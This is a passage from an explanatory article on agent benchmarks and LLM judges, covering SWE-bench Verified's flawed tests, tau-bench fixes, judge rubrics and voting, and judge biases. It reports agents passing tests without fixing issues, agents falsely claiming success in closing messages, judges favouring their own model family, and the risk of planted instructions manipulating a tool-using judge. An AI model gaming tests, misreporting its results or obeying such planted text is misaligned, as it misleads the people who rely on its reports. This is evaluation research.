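τ-bench came out in June 2024. Its 2025 successor, τ²-bench, added a telecom domain but left the airline and retail errors in place, according to Cuadron and colleagues. The corrections came with τ³-bench in March 2026, and Sierra's code repository lists more than 75 task fixes. They replace incorrect expected actions, clear up ambiguities, and tighten the grading criteria to match the written policy and what the simulated systems do. Sierra credits many of the fixes to outside audits, especially Amazon's, and to several contributions from Anthropic. The τ³-bench announcement doesn't mention the idle agent. Airline scores from before and after the release aren't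 comparable, even where the task names are the same.

### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of an issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch. The grader then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen, and the patch must pass them all. Some of these tests failed before the original fix, and others check that the patch hasn't broken anything.

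Running tests is among the most objective ways to grade code, but the tests in SWE-bench came from programmers who were checking their own fixes and had no reason to allow for different ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and discard the unfair ones. OpenAI published the result, a set of 500 tasks called SWE-bench Verified, in August 2024, and AI companies soon made it a standard part of their model announcements.

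Some incorrect patches pass SWE-bench's tests. Zhu and colleagues give an example from the original benchmark, where the task was to fix how seaborn, a Python charting library, fits curves to data with missing values. A correct fix ignores any row with a blank in either column. A patch from an IBM agent removed the blanks from each column separately, and raised an error only if the two columns then had different lengths. Suppose the *x* column is 1, blank, 3, 4 and the *y* column is 2, 4, 6, blank. The only complete rows are (1, 2) and (3, 6). The patch leaves 1, 3, 4 and 2, 4, 6, which have the same length, so it would fit a curve through (1, 2), (3, 4) and (4, 6) without any warning. The test missed this error because its blanks were in the same rows of both columns.

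OpenAI's review didn't remove every test of this kind. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work by Yu and colleagues, who found that agents could pass about 5% of the Verified tasks without fixing the issue. This inflated performance by only around 2%, but it made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong. A correct patch may also be badly written. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed, often because of code quality or readability.

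Tests that rejected correct patches were a bigger problem. OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests required implementation details that didn't matter. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned, and the other seven tasks had various other problems.

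Tests can reject a correct patch when they depend on details missing from the task description. One task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, is to add type hints to the tool's diagrams. The tests import `get_annotation`, a function written for the original fix, but that name does not appear in the issue. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function therefore crashes the tests before they check anything. In a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the original fix dealt with three separate issues, but the description covers only one. Models often fixed that one and failed the tests for the other two. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes another fault in datasets of this kind, where tests require the exact wording of an error message that the task never gives. Human annotators had marked some of those tests as adequate.

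The 59.4% is a share of only the tasks that o3 found hard. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full benchmark, so an agent that failed all of them and solved every other task would score about 84%. The best published score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's statement, which in theory left only about three points to gain.

GPT-5.2 still solved 31 faulty tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, needs a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't require, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each could reproduce original fixes or details of task descriptions, which is evidence that they had seen some of the tasks in training. On a task with an overly strict test, a model that has memorized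 the original fix can pass while a better programmer fails, so a higher score may just mean that the model has seen more of the benchmark.

In February 2026, OpenAI concluded that higher scores on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflected meaningful gains in real programming ability. It stopped reporting the score and asked other developers to do the same. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, although it still runs 484 of the 500 tasks.

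OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place, but later withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's later audit of the 731 public tasks, reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so they must have been passing some of the broken tasks. This is less surprising given that one of the main faults was tests that pass incomplete fixes. The engineers chose this as the leading problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, more than twice the share in the agents' review.

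### Repairs that worked

The most useful warning sign is a task that almost every agent fails, especially if stronger agents fail it more often than weaker ones. Kirgis and colleagues began with such tasks. They then gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the trajectory, policy and reference answer for failed runs, and asked whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. GPT-5 caught 23 of the 25 tasks that the manual review found faulty and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 24, but they also flagged 12 and 9 sound tasks, respectively. With that many false alarms, models are better suited to choosing tasks for human review than to deciding which ones to delete. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) similarly uses an agent to help human experts review benchmarks in which models write database queries. The agent tests a reference query by running its own queries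 step by step, then writes a report for the experts.

Users also find faults, and their reports led to many of the fixes in version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks. The maintainers changed 28 tasks, and the biggest improvements came in tasks with outdated software, unsuitable resources or poor specifications. After the changes, no task in the benchmark remained unsolved.

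Every leaderboard should include the score of an agent that does nothing, which takes almost no resources to run. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA came with results for a trivial baseline, a search engine. Unexpectedly easy passes are also worth investigating. They helped Zhu and colleagues repair CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, where the checklist removed an overestimate of 33 points.

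The checklist also recommends an automatic solver that completes every task, to prove that a solution exists. This catches broken tools and impossible dates, but it can't catch a wrong reference answer if the solver just replays that answer. Zhu and colleagues gave τ-bench full marks for verified reference answers, solvable tasks and a reference solution that could serve as a solver, yet two later audits found faults in about half of its airline tasks. A stronger test is whether some agent or person can reach a result that the grader accepts, using only what the task provides. All tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 meet that standard.

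When a request has more than one good outcome, the simplest fix is to list them all. In one airline task, the reference answer booked a flight with no checked bags, although the customer could equally have had three free ones. Cuadron and colleagues' version accepts either. For another booking, it accepts 0, 3, 6 or 9 bags in total, with the same flights, passengers and payments in each case. The grader is still a program that gives repeatable verdicts, but it fails fewer good runs. It will still fail any good outcome missing from the list.

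## How does an LLM judge grade an agent's run?

An LLM judge compares a run with a written description of success, so it doesn't need a list of every good outcome and can pass one that the benchmark's designers never thought of. But its verdict depends on what the prompt contains and on how much the judge has to read and answer at once.

### One judgement, from prompt to score

Suppose the rebooking agent looks up the customer's booking, finds flight NA203 and calls `change_flight` straight away, without asking the customer to confirm. The function returns "change confirmed", and the agent tells the customer about the new flight. The benchmark's software then puts together a prompt for the judge. A full one would contain these parts:

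| Part of the prompt | In this example | What it tells the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "Move my booking to the 9:00 flight on 12 May" | What the customer wanted |
| Policy | Get consent before any change | Which steps the airline requires |
| Tool definitions | `change_flight` takes a booking, a flight and a date | Whether a call is valid |
| Trajectory | All messages, calls and results, in order | What the agent did |
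| Reference answer | K7QX2M on NA203, 12 May | Which outcome is correct |
| Rubric item | "Did the agent get consent before the change?" | Which question to answer |

The judge might return this:

```
{"check_id": "consent",
 "reasoning": "The agent changed the flight before the customer agreed.",
 "result": "fail"}
```

A program reads the `result` field and records a fail for this item. The reasoning doesn't affect the score, but it helps a person check the verdict. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) use this format for coding agents in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* If they can't extract a verdict from the judge's answer, they assign one at random.

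Most benchmarks leave some of these parts out. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), the judge gets the goal, the agent's actions and reasoning, the first and last screenshots, and a text outline of the final web page. *TimeWarp* (2026), another web benchmark, gives its judge only the goal, a reference answer and the agent's answer. The judge then only has to compare two short texts, and it agreed with humans on 98.5% of 200 runs. In a smaller test, its one notable error was failing a list for being in the wrong order when the order didn't matter. A prompt this short wouldn't work for the rebooking, because the agent's closing message doesn't show that it didn't get the customer's consent.

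### Verdicts, comparisons and rubrics

In the simplest design, an LLM judge decides whether one run succeeded, which suits leaderboards that report success rates. The judge can answer other questions in the same call. For example, the judge in *Structured Distillation* also reports whether the agent got stuck in a loop and whether it caused side effects, and rates its efficiency on a four-point scale.

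A judge can also compare two runs and pick the better one. This works well for research reports and other open-ended work, where "better" is easier to define than "good enough". It works badly for the rebooking task, because if one agent never changes the flight and the other moves it to the wrong day, the judge may pick a winner even though both failed. Comparing every pair of 20 models also takes 190 comparisons per task, and a verdict can depend on which run comes first in the prompt.

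With a rubric, the judge answers several narrower questions. A rubric for the rebooking might have four criteria: the right flight, consent before the change, a correct description of the fare difference, and no other changes to the booking. If the agent above met all but the second, it would score 75% under a plain average and 0 if every criterion were mandatory. A third option is to set a pass mark. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses 0.8 when it converts people's rubric scores into passes and fails, so the agent would narrowly fail with 0.75.

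A rubric can cover how an agent worked as well as the result. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), the judge goes through every step of a desktop task and decides which subgoal the step serves, whether that subgoal is feasible at that point, and whether the step makes progress. Grading the process is more subjective than checking an outcome, and the judge in *The Art of Building Verifiers* agreed with people less often on process than on success.

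### How well do judges check a single criterion?

Peng and colleagues built RuVerBench to answer this. It has 2,458 items, each with an agent's output, one criterion, and a human label for whether the output meets that criterion. Of these, 1,615 concern deep research, where an agent gathers sources and writes a report, and 843 concern the trajectories of coding agents. The reports average 7,100 tokens (the word fragments that models read), and the trajectories average 49,400.

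Two groups of people labelled every item separately and agreed on 90.4% of them (kappa 0.81). The researchers then rechecked the disagreements. They had already removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as one that asked for the "most up-to-date" information without giving a date. Judges may do worse on rubrics that still contain such criteria.

The benchmark reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: satisfied criteria that the judge passes and unsatisfied criteria that it fails. In coding, 698 of the 843 criteria are satisfied, so a judge that passed everything would be right 83% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%. Peng and colleagues calculate the figure for four categories in each domain and average them. They tested 18 models, including these:

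| Judge | Deep research | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| Hired annotators | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| Researchers' own annotators | 93.6 | 86.2 |

In each domain, the best model scores between the two human groups. The comparison slightly favours the humans, because the final labels come from their verdicts. The smaller Qwen model is slightly behind on research reports but far behind on coding trajectories, which are about seven times as long, with evidence scattered across tool calls, failed attempts and repairs.

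Even a good judge makes enough mistakes to matter when a rubric is long and every criterion is mandatory. If each verdict has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the judge grades all the criteria in a ten-criterion rubric correctly for only about 35% of runs.

Peng and colleagues found two main kinds of error. Sometimes a judge accepts partial evidence as full compliance. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to paste a secret key, and the agent refuses but quotes a confidential instruction in its refusal. The judge still passes the agent on the criterion of not revealing the system prompt, apparently because the agent was right to refuse. At other times the judge adds a requirement that isn't in the rubric, such as specific wording.

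Different judge models make different errors. In coding, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional steps as compulsory, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. The three models' errors overlapped by only about 21% in coding and 16% in research. Telling a judge to be stricter doesn't reliably help, since a stricter prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's coding score by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

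### Several criteria per call, several votes per criterion

Checking criteria one at a time uses many tokens because the judge has to read the whole run again for each one. For an average coding trajectory with ten criteria, the judge reads about 494,000 tokens over ten calls. It would read about 99,000 over two calls with five criteria each.

The saving comes with a large drop in accuracy. The table shows how balanced accuracy changed, compared with grading one criterion per call, for four of the six models that Peng and colleagues tested on coding runs.

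| Criteria per call | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM-5.1 | Seed 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20.0 | −8.9 | −4.9 | −1.9 |
| 3 | −25.6 | −27.8 | −19.3 | −11.5 |
| 4 | −31.3 | −26.0 | −23.0 | −15.7 |
| 5 | −19.7 | −31.6 | −35.4 | −25.8 |

The exact sizes of the losses are uncertain because these tests used only a fifth of the benchmark. If the mix of labels is the same, that fifth would include only about 29 unsatisfied coding criteria, so one changed verdict could move a score by about two points. But all six models lost accuracy with four or five criteria per call, and most of the losses are far too large to be explained by chance changes in a few verdicts. On research reports, the changes ranged from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3. Batching is therefore reasonable for a short report, but it saves the most tokens on long trajectories, where it also reduces accuracy the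 most.

Majority voting spends more to gain accuracy. The same judge answers the same question several times, and the most common answer wins. If each answer is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the majority of three is right with probability

$$P_3 = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If each vote is independent and correct with probability $p = 0.8$, the majority of three votes is correct about 90% of the time, and the majority of five is correct 94% of the time. With $p = 0.4$, three votes lower the chance of a correct verdict to 35% and five lower it to 32%. Voting therefore corrects occasional errors, but it makes an error more likely when the judge makes it more than half the time.

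In RuVerBench, five votes raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's coding score by 4.3 points and Kimi K2.6's by 3.0, at five times the cost of a single vote. No model gained more than 1.2 points on research reports. Most of the benefit came within three to five votes, and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B scored 3.6 points worse on coding with nine votes. For about a fifth of the criteria, its votes were usually wrong. Different models make different mistakes, so a vote among several models might correct some of these errors.

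### How WebJudge shortens a run

Screenshots make long runs even harder to judge. An agent operating a website may produce more than a hundred, but the judge needs only a few. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) developed WebJudge to find those few. They built it for Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites.

Suppose the rebooking agent uses the airline's website and leaves 60 screenshots. WebJudge grades the run in three steps:

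1. A model reads the task and lists its key points, such as the booking, the 9:00 departure and the date.
2. The model describes each screenshot and scores its relevance from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps those that score 3 or more.
3. The model reads the task, the key points, the full list of actions and the selected screenshots, then returns "success" or "failure".

This takes 62 calls: one for the key points, 60 for the screenshots and one for the verdict. A later version, WebJudge-7B, uses a small specialised model for the screenshots, so a run of any length needs only two calls to a large model.

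WebJudge's final prompt includes strict rules. For example, if the task asks for products between \$25 and \$200, a filter set to \$0–\$200 counts as a failure. WebJudge also ignores the agent's closing message, because agents sometimes claimed to have succeeded when they hadn't.

Xue and colleagues ran six web agents on the tasks and had at least two people label each run. They then compared WebJudge with two earlier judges, using the same pair of OpenAI models for all three.

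| Judge | Main evidence | Agreement with GPT-4o | Agreement with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Evaluation | Last screenshot, actions | 79.4% | 79.5% |
| WebVoyager | All screenshots, closing message | 73.9% | 78.7% |
| WebJudge | Selected screenshots, actions | 83.6% | 85.7% |

WebJudge-7B reached 87.0% agreement with people. When both judges used GPT-4o, WebJudge's advantage over Autonomous Evaluation was largest for Operator, OpenAI's browser agent at the time, whose runs often exceeded 100 screenshots. WebJudge agreed with people on 81.8% of Operator's runs, while Autonomous Evaluation, which saw only the last screenshot, agreed on 71.7%. The comparison with WebVoyager is harder to interpret because that judge also receives the agent's closing message but not the list of actions. Xue and colleagues attribute WebVoyager's false passes mainly to false claims in those messages.

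The same grading procedure can be lenient or strict depending on the judge model. Operator's success rate was 61.3% when people graded its runs, 71.8% using WebJudge with GPT-4o, and 58.3% using WebJudge with o4-mini. On the web trajectories that Lù and colleagues collected, o4-mini had a precision of 82.0% but identified only 47.8% of the successes, while GPT-4o had a precision of 73.7% and identified 71.2%.

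Later judges build on this design. *StructAgent* (2026) used the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B in a similar judge, which agreed with people on 129 of 150 runs. It made 14 false fails and 7 false passes, so it misgraded 14% of runs but understated the success rate by only 4.7 points. The judge in *WebRetriever* (2026) also uses fixed rules and the requests the browser sends to the website. A request can show which filter the website applied, even if the screenshot is unclear. This judge reached 97.0% agreement on Online-Mind2Web runs by three of the agents, compared with 84.7–87.2% for versions of WebJudge. It also used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the extra evidence may explain only part of the gain.

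### What a shortened record hides

WebJudge's filter keeps screenshots that relate to the task. If the rebooking agent also opened and cancelled another customer's booking, the filter might score the screenshot of that page a 2 and drop it. The action list would still contain the clicks, but the judge might not be able to determine what they did.

Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, measured how much hiding parts of a run's record affects judges' verdicts. They showed judges about 2,200 recorded runs and pairs of runs from four benchmarks, using both the usual record and three versions with parts hidden. One version replaced several smaller actions with a single action, another showed part of the work only as a request to a second agent and its reply, and the third replaced an early stretch of the history with a marker. The agents' behaviour and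 the correct verdicts were the same in every version.

Of the verdicts that were correct on the usual record, 31.0% became wrong or disappeared when actions were grouped, 30.9% when work was delegated, and 20.3% when early history was missing. In the rebooking example, grouping could reduce the search, the question to the customer and the change to the single line "rebooked customer", leaving the judge unable to check whether the customer had consented.

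Some of these failures are worse than others. With grouped actions, judges that answered directly gave a wrong verdict in 15.8% of cases and no verdict in 0.7%. Judges that first had to identify their evidence gave a wrong verdict in 10.6% of cases and no verdict in 24.0%. If the record no longer shows whether the customer agreed, "can't tell" is the right answer. A leaderboard needs a rule for such runs, and having a person review them is safer than counting them as failures.

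The headline rates also include some ordinary inconsistency. They cover only verdicts that were initially correct, so they leave out changes from wrong to right. On one benchmark, most direct judges had a balanced accuracy of only 55–62% even with the usual record, so some of the verdicts that later changed were probably lucky guesses. In a smaller test with two models and two benchmarks, asking again with the same hidden evidence recovered 23–33% of the failures.

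Restoring the evidence helped much more, recovering 85.5% of failures in the main experiment and overturning only 5.2% of the verdicts that had stayed correct. In the smaller test, full restoration recovered 74–83% of failures, while restoring only the names of the actions and tools, without their arguments or results, recovered 34–54%. A benchmark that shortens its runs should therefore keep the full record and let the judge consult it.

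### Judges that gather evidence

*AgentHorizon* (2026) distinguishes a direct judge, which receives a fixed record in one request, from an agentic judge, which can use tools to search the record. Other agentic judges can also inspect the agent's work. The judge in *WeaveBench* (2026), which runs on GPT-5.5, opens the files the agent produced, views images and goes back to suspicious parts of the trajectory. In the rebooking, such a judge could read the customer's messages and then check the database for changes to any other booking.

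A survey by You et al. describes agentic judging as a loop. The judge chooses a check, receives the result, adds it to the evidence it has collected, and then either checks something else or gives a verdict. Some systems follow a fixed list of checks, while others choose the next check based on earlier results. Several models voting on the same question don't count as an agentic judge under the survey's definition, because none of them checks anything new.

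The survey's comparison doesn't show that agentic judges are better in general, because their gains were uneven. On RM-Bench, where judges pick the better of two answers, the agentic judge TIR-Judge scored 83.7%, while the best ordinary judge scored 73.9%. The other four agentic judges scored 50.2–66.9%, below all three ordinary ones. On the similar JudgeBench, the best ordinary judge scored 67.7% and TIR-Judge 66.7%. The judges used different underlying models, so the cause of these gaps is hard to identify. You et al. also point out that tests with fixed pairs of answers only partly measure a judge's ability to seek evidence. Such tests often provide no database or file to inspect.

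*AJ-Bench* tests this more directly. It recreates the final state of the files, databases and office documents, and compares the same model with and without tools on 516 trajectories. With tools, GPT-5 mini's F1 score rose from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are. GPT-5 mini gained 31 points on PowerPoint tasks, though on only 42 trajectories, and less than 2 on database tasks. The database gain may be small because a record of database calls already contains most of the evidence in text.

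Tools can make up for a weaker model. Gemini 3 Pro had the best score without tools, 75.1, but DeepSeek V3.2 with tools beat it. GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 at low reasoning effort and 76.0 at medium, which also beat Gemini. Its score fell to 73.8 at high effort, so more reasoning doesn't always help. Allowing DeepSeek more rounds of interaction did raise its scores.

The tools also have to give the judge the evidence it needs. The judge in *OpenComputer* (2026) can request more screenshots, but it can't query the applications directly. It matched human verdicts on 95 of 120 tasks, while a program that inspected the applications' state matched 113. A judge may also not use its access well. In Sheshanarayana and Goli's experiment, judges that could request the hidden steps lost 25.0% of their correct verdicts when actions were grouped, compared with 16.4% for judges that answered directly.

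Every extra check adds cost and delay, and You et al. warn that a judge can look in the wrong place or misread what it finds. Giving the judge tools also creates security risks. A web page or file could contain instructions that manipulate the judge, and a judge with write access to the airline's database could change the booking it was supposed to inspect. Read-only access to a copy of the database would prevent the second problem.

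## What biases do LLM judges have, and how large are they?

An LLM judge is biased when its mistakes mostly go the same way, which can happen even with a complete record and the right tools. Adding tasks to a benchmark tends to even out random mistakes but doesn't reduce bias. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues described three biases in judges of chatbot answers: a preference for answers in a particular position in the prompt, for longer answers, and for the judge's own output. Later studies added biases involving style, leniency and the use of rating scales. Most measurements still come from written answers, and only some of these biases can affect the grading of an agent's run.

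### Which answer comes first

A judge that compares two answers should pick the same one whichever comes first in the prompt. To test this, researchers show the judge each pair twice, swapping their order the second time, and count the flips, or cases where the winner changes.

Suppose a judge compares runs by agents A and B on 100 tasks, in both orders.

| Verdicts in the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
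| A wins both times | 37 |
| B wins both times | 33 |
| The run shown first wins both times | 25 |
| The run shown second wins both times | 5 |

The verdict flips on 30 pairs when the order is swapped. On 25 of these the judge picks whichever agent is shown first, and on the other 5 it picks whichever is shown second. A benchmark that always showed A first would give A 37 + 25 = 62 wins and B 33 + 5 = 38, a lead of 24. If it always showed B first, B would win by 58 to 42. The verdicts that don't depend on order favour A by only 37 to 33. Order can also hide a lead: if A had won 45 pairs in both orders and B 25, with the same 30 flips, showing B first would give each agent 50 wins.

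*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran judges on the same pairs in the same order, at the setting meant to keep their output fixed, and some verdicts still flipped. A fair test for order bias therefore also reruns the judge without swapping the order, and compares the flip rates with and without the swap.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, cite earlier studies with flip rates of 25–50%. Their own tests of 16 judges, run in March and April 2026, found a median flip rate of 9% on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers, and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, found much higher rates when four judges compared news summaries of nearly equal length, with no option to call a tie. The rates ranged from 24% for gpt-oss-120b to 53% for DeepSeek V3.1, which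 is close to the 50% expected from random guessing. In seven of eight settings, the judge favoured the summary placed next to the article in the prompt, whether that was the first or the second.

Position bias depends on the task as well as the model. When *BayesJudge* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on pairs of summaries, the order of the summaries affected the verdict for 908 pairs. The judge chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 of these pairs, and whichever came first for one. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that the same model favoured one position by only about four percentage points.

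Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, calls order bias negligible in five judges. But that test used pairs of identical answers and let the judges call a tie, which is easy when the answers match word for word. It doesn't show whether order bias is also negligible when two different answers are similar in quality.

The standard remedy is to judge every pair in both orders and count a flip as a tie, which doubles the cost. In Soumik's experiments, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human preferences by 4.7 points, but the gain wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Judging in both orders with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning raised agreement by 7.5 points for that model and 11.5 for Claude Sonnet 4, also at double the cost. Counting flips as ties also loses information, because some flipped pairs have a slight but real difference in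 quality. Zarei and colleagues instead let the judge answer "equal" and had it consider each criterion before choosing. Together, these changes cut disagreement between the two orders by 44–65%.

Randomising the order takes no extra work and prevents one agent from always having the better position, but it leaves noise. In the example above, each agent would have an even chance of winning each of the 30 flipped pairs, so A's total would typically land within about three wins of 52.

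The order in which a judge sees two runs matters on leaderboards that compare agents in pairs, but not when the judge passes or fails a single run. These flip rates all come from written answers, and the studies didn't measure how often verdicts flip on pairs of long agent runs.

### Longer answers and longer runs

Longer answers may contain more of what the user asked for, so a judge that usually picks them isn't necessarily biased. To test for length bias, researchers have to change the length without changing the quality. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) recounts early work which found that GPT-4 favoured longer answers of comparable quality.

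Soumik paired answers with expanded versions about 2.8 times as long, written so that a fair judge would call a tie. On a scale from −1 (always prefers the shorter answer) to +1 (always prefers the longer), Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version, at −0.12. When Soumik truncated answers so that they were missing content, all five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time.

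Norman and colleagues report almost no length bias in any of 21 judges. The correlation between the verdict and the difference in length never exceeded 0.011. Zarei and colleagues calculated a similar measure on summaries and got about 0.25. Both studies tested GPT-4o-mini and gpt-oss-120b, so progress in the models can't explain the gap. It must come from the task, the prompt or how each team calculated the correlation. Norman and colleagues warn against concluding that the problem is solved.

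The most direct remedy for length bias is to make the answers equally long. Zarei and colleagues limited each summary to a tenth of its article's length, had a program count the words, and sent the summary back for revision until it was within 10% of the target. The longer summary's share of wins in decided comparisons fell from 74% to 57%, and winners were then only about one word longer than losers on average. The amount of revision needed depends on the model, as 60% of gpt-oss-120b's first drafts were within the limit but only 7% of GLM-4.5-Air's were.

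A benchmark can't do this to an agent's run without changing the task, because some agents need more steps than others. The effect can still influence pass-or-fail grading if a judge takes a long trajectory as evidence of thorough work. *BabelJudge* (2026) tests for this by padding a correct trajectory with extra steps and counting how often the judge prefers the padded version. That test compares two runs, however, and none of these studies measures how much padding shifts a pass rate.

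The closest evidence comes from simulated doctor-patient consultations, which have several turns but no tool calls. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had judges rank eight such conversations at a time. In versions with four to eight turns, conversations with responses twice as long ranked about three places higher. This is only an association, and some of the longer responses may have been better.

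### Favouring the judge's own family

A judge shows self-preference when it rates its own output higher than the output deserves. It shows family preference when it does the same for a related model, such as one from the same company. According to *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models could recognise their own writing, and that the models best at recognising it also favoured it most.

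A judge may prefer its own output because that output is better, so the preference alone doesn't show bias. Ansari and colleagues had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had the same models rank the unlabelled answers. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other seven judges also placed them near the top.

So Ansari and colleagues compared how different judges ranked the same answer. They took the average rank that the other seven models gave an answer and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it. The two columns of ranks below follow from their published averages, to within rounding.

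| Author of the answer | Rank from the other judges | Rank from itself | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 |

All eight models ranked themselves higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Claude Opus 5's figure is hard to compare with the rest because the other judges already ranked it second, so it could move itself up by one place at most. Showing the judges who wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect, so seeing the names didn't cause it. The comparison is weak because the other judges may be wrong and the doctors' own review of the answers was incomplete.

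Tasks that a program can check don't have this problem. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, turned hidden software tests and instructions such as "no commas" into pass-or-fail criteria. They measured how often a judge passed an output on a criterion it had failed. For software tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely to make this mistake on its own code as on code by unrelated models, and GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely. For the written instructions, most judges' ratios were only slightly above one, and just two ratios were clearly different from one.

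GPT-5's ratio of 20 is large, but it compares small error rates, since the model judged 97% of the software tests correctly. The ratio may also have a cause other than self-preference. A model that misreads a problem when writing a program may misread it the same way when judging, and so pass its own mistake.

A related explanation for apparent self-preference is that judges are unreliable on questions they can't answer. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this. They took cases where a judge had given the worse of two answers and measured how likely it was to vote for that answer, then measured again with an equally bad answer from another model in its place. Only the difference counts as self-preference. In one set of open-ended questions, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own worse answer with a probability of 39%, but only about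 7 percentage points remained after the control. For Gemma 2 9B, 23 of 44 points remained. When they applied the control to four earlier studies, only about half of the results stayed statistically significant. They tested older models, so the proportion may be different for current ones.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of real favouritism towards a judge's own model family, even though no judge saw its own output. The study used four families of older open-weight models. A simple comparison of how each judge treated its own family and the others made Qwen look biased by 16 points and Yi not at all, mostly because Qwen wrote better answers and Yi worse ones. The study also measured how much more support each family got from its own judge than from the other three. On this measure, Qwen and Yi both had a bias of 7.6 points, and the four families ranged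 from 3.4 to 8.4. Controlling for human preferences on a smaller set of pairs didn't reduce the effect.

Much of a judge's preference for related models seems to come from familiarity. A related model's text is more predictable to the judge, and allowing for this reduced Awuni and colleagues' estimate of the preference by 61%. This fits the finding that hiding the author's name makes little difference, though it doesn't prove that familiarity is the cause.

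These studies suggest that raw figures overstate self-preference but that a smaller bias remains. Not every model has it, as *Play Favorites* (2025) found almost no self-preference in two older Claude models and negative self-preference in Llama 3 8B. For a leaderboard, the size of the bias matters more than its cause, because a judge that passes its own family's bad code inflates that family's score, whether the code looks familiar or the judge makes the same mistake.

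LLM judges also favour their own model family when they grade agents. *GAUGE* (2026) compared a Claude Opus 4.8 judge with a GPT-5.5 judge on agents that serve simulated customers. The Claude judge scored Claude agents higher than the GPT judge did, and its margin over the GPT judge was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for other agents, on a seven-point scale. A GPT judge that undervalued Claude agents would produce the same result, so the difference can't be attributed to either judge alone. The two judges still ranked the agents very similarly, with a correlation of 0.92. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), which is about agents that handle complaints, all four judges favoured their own family, GPT-5 the least.

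Using a judge from a model family with no agent on the leaderboard removes the direct conflict of interest at no extra cost per run, but most of the strongest judges come from companies whose agents are being compared. Pass-or-fail criteria also help, since Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference when judges compared two outputs directly.

### Polished answers and claims of success

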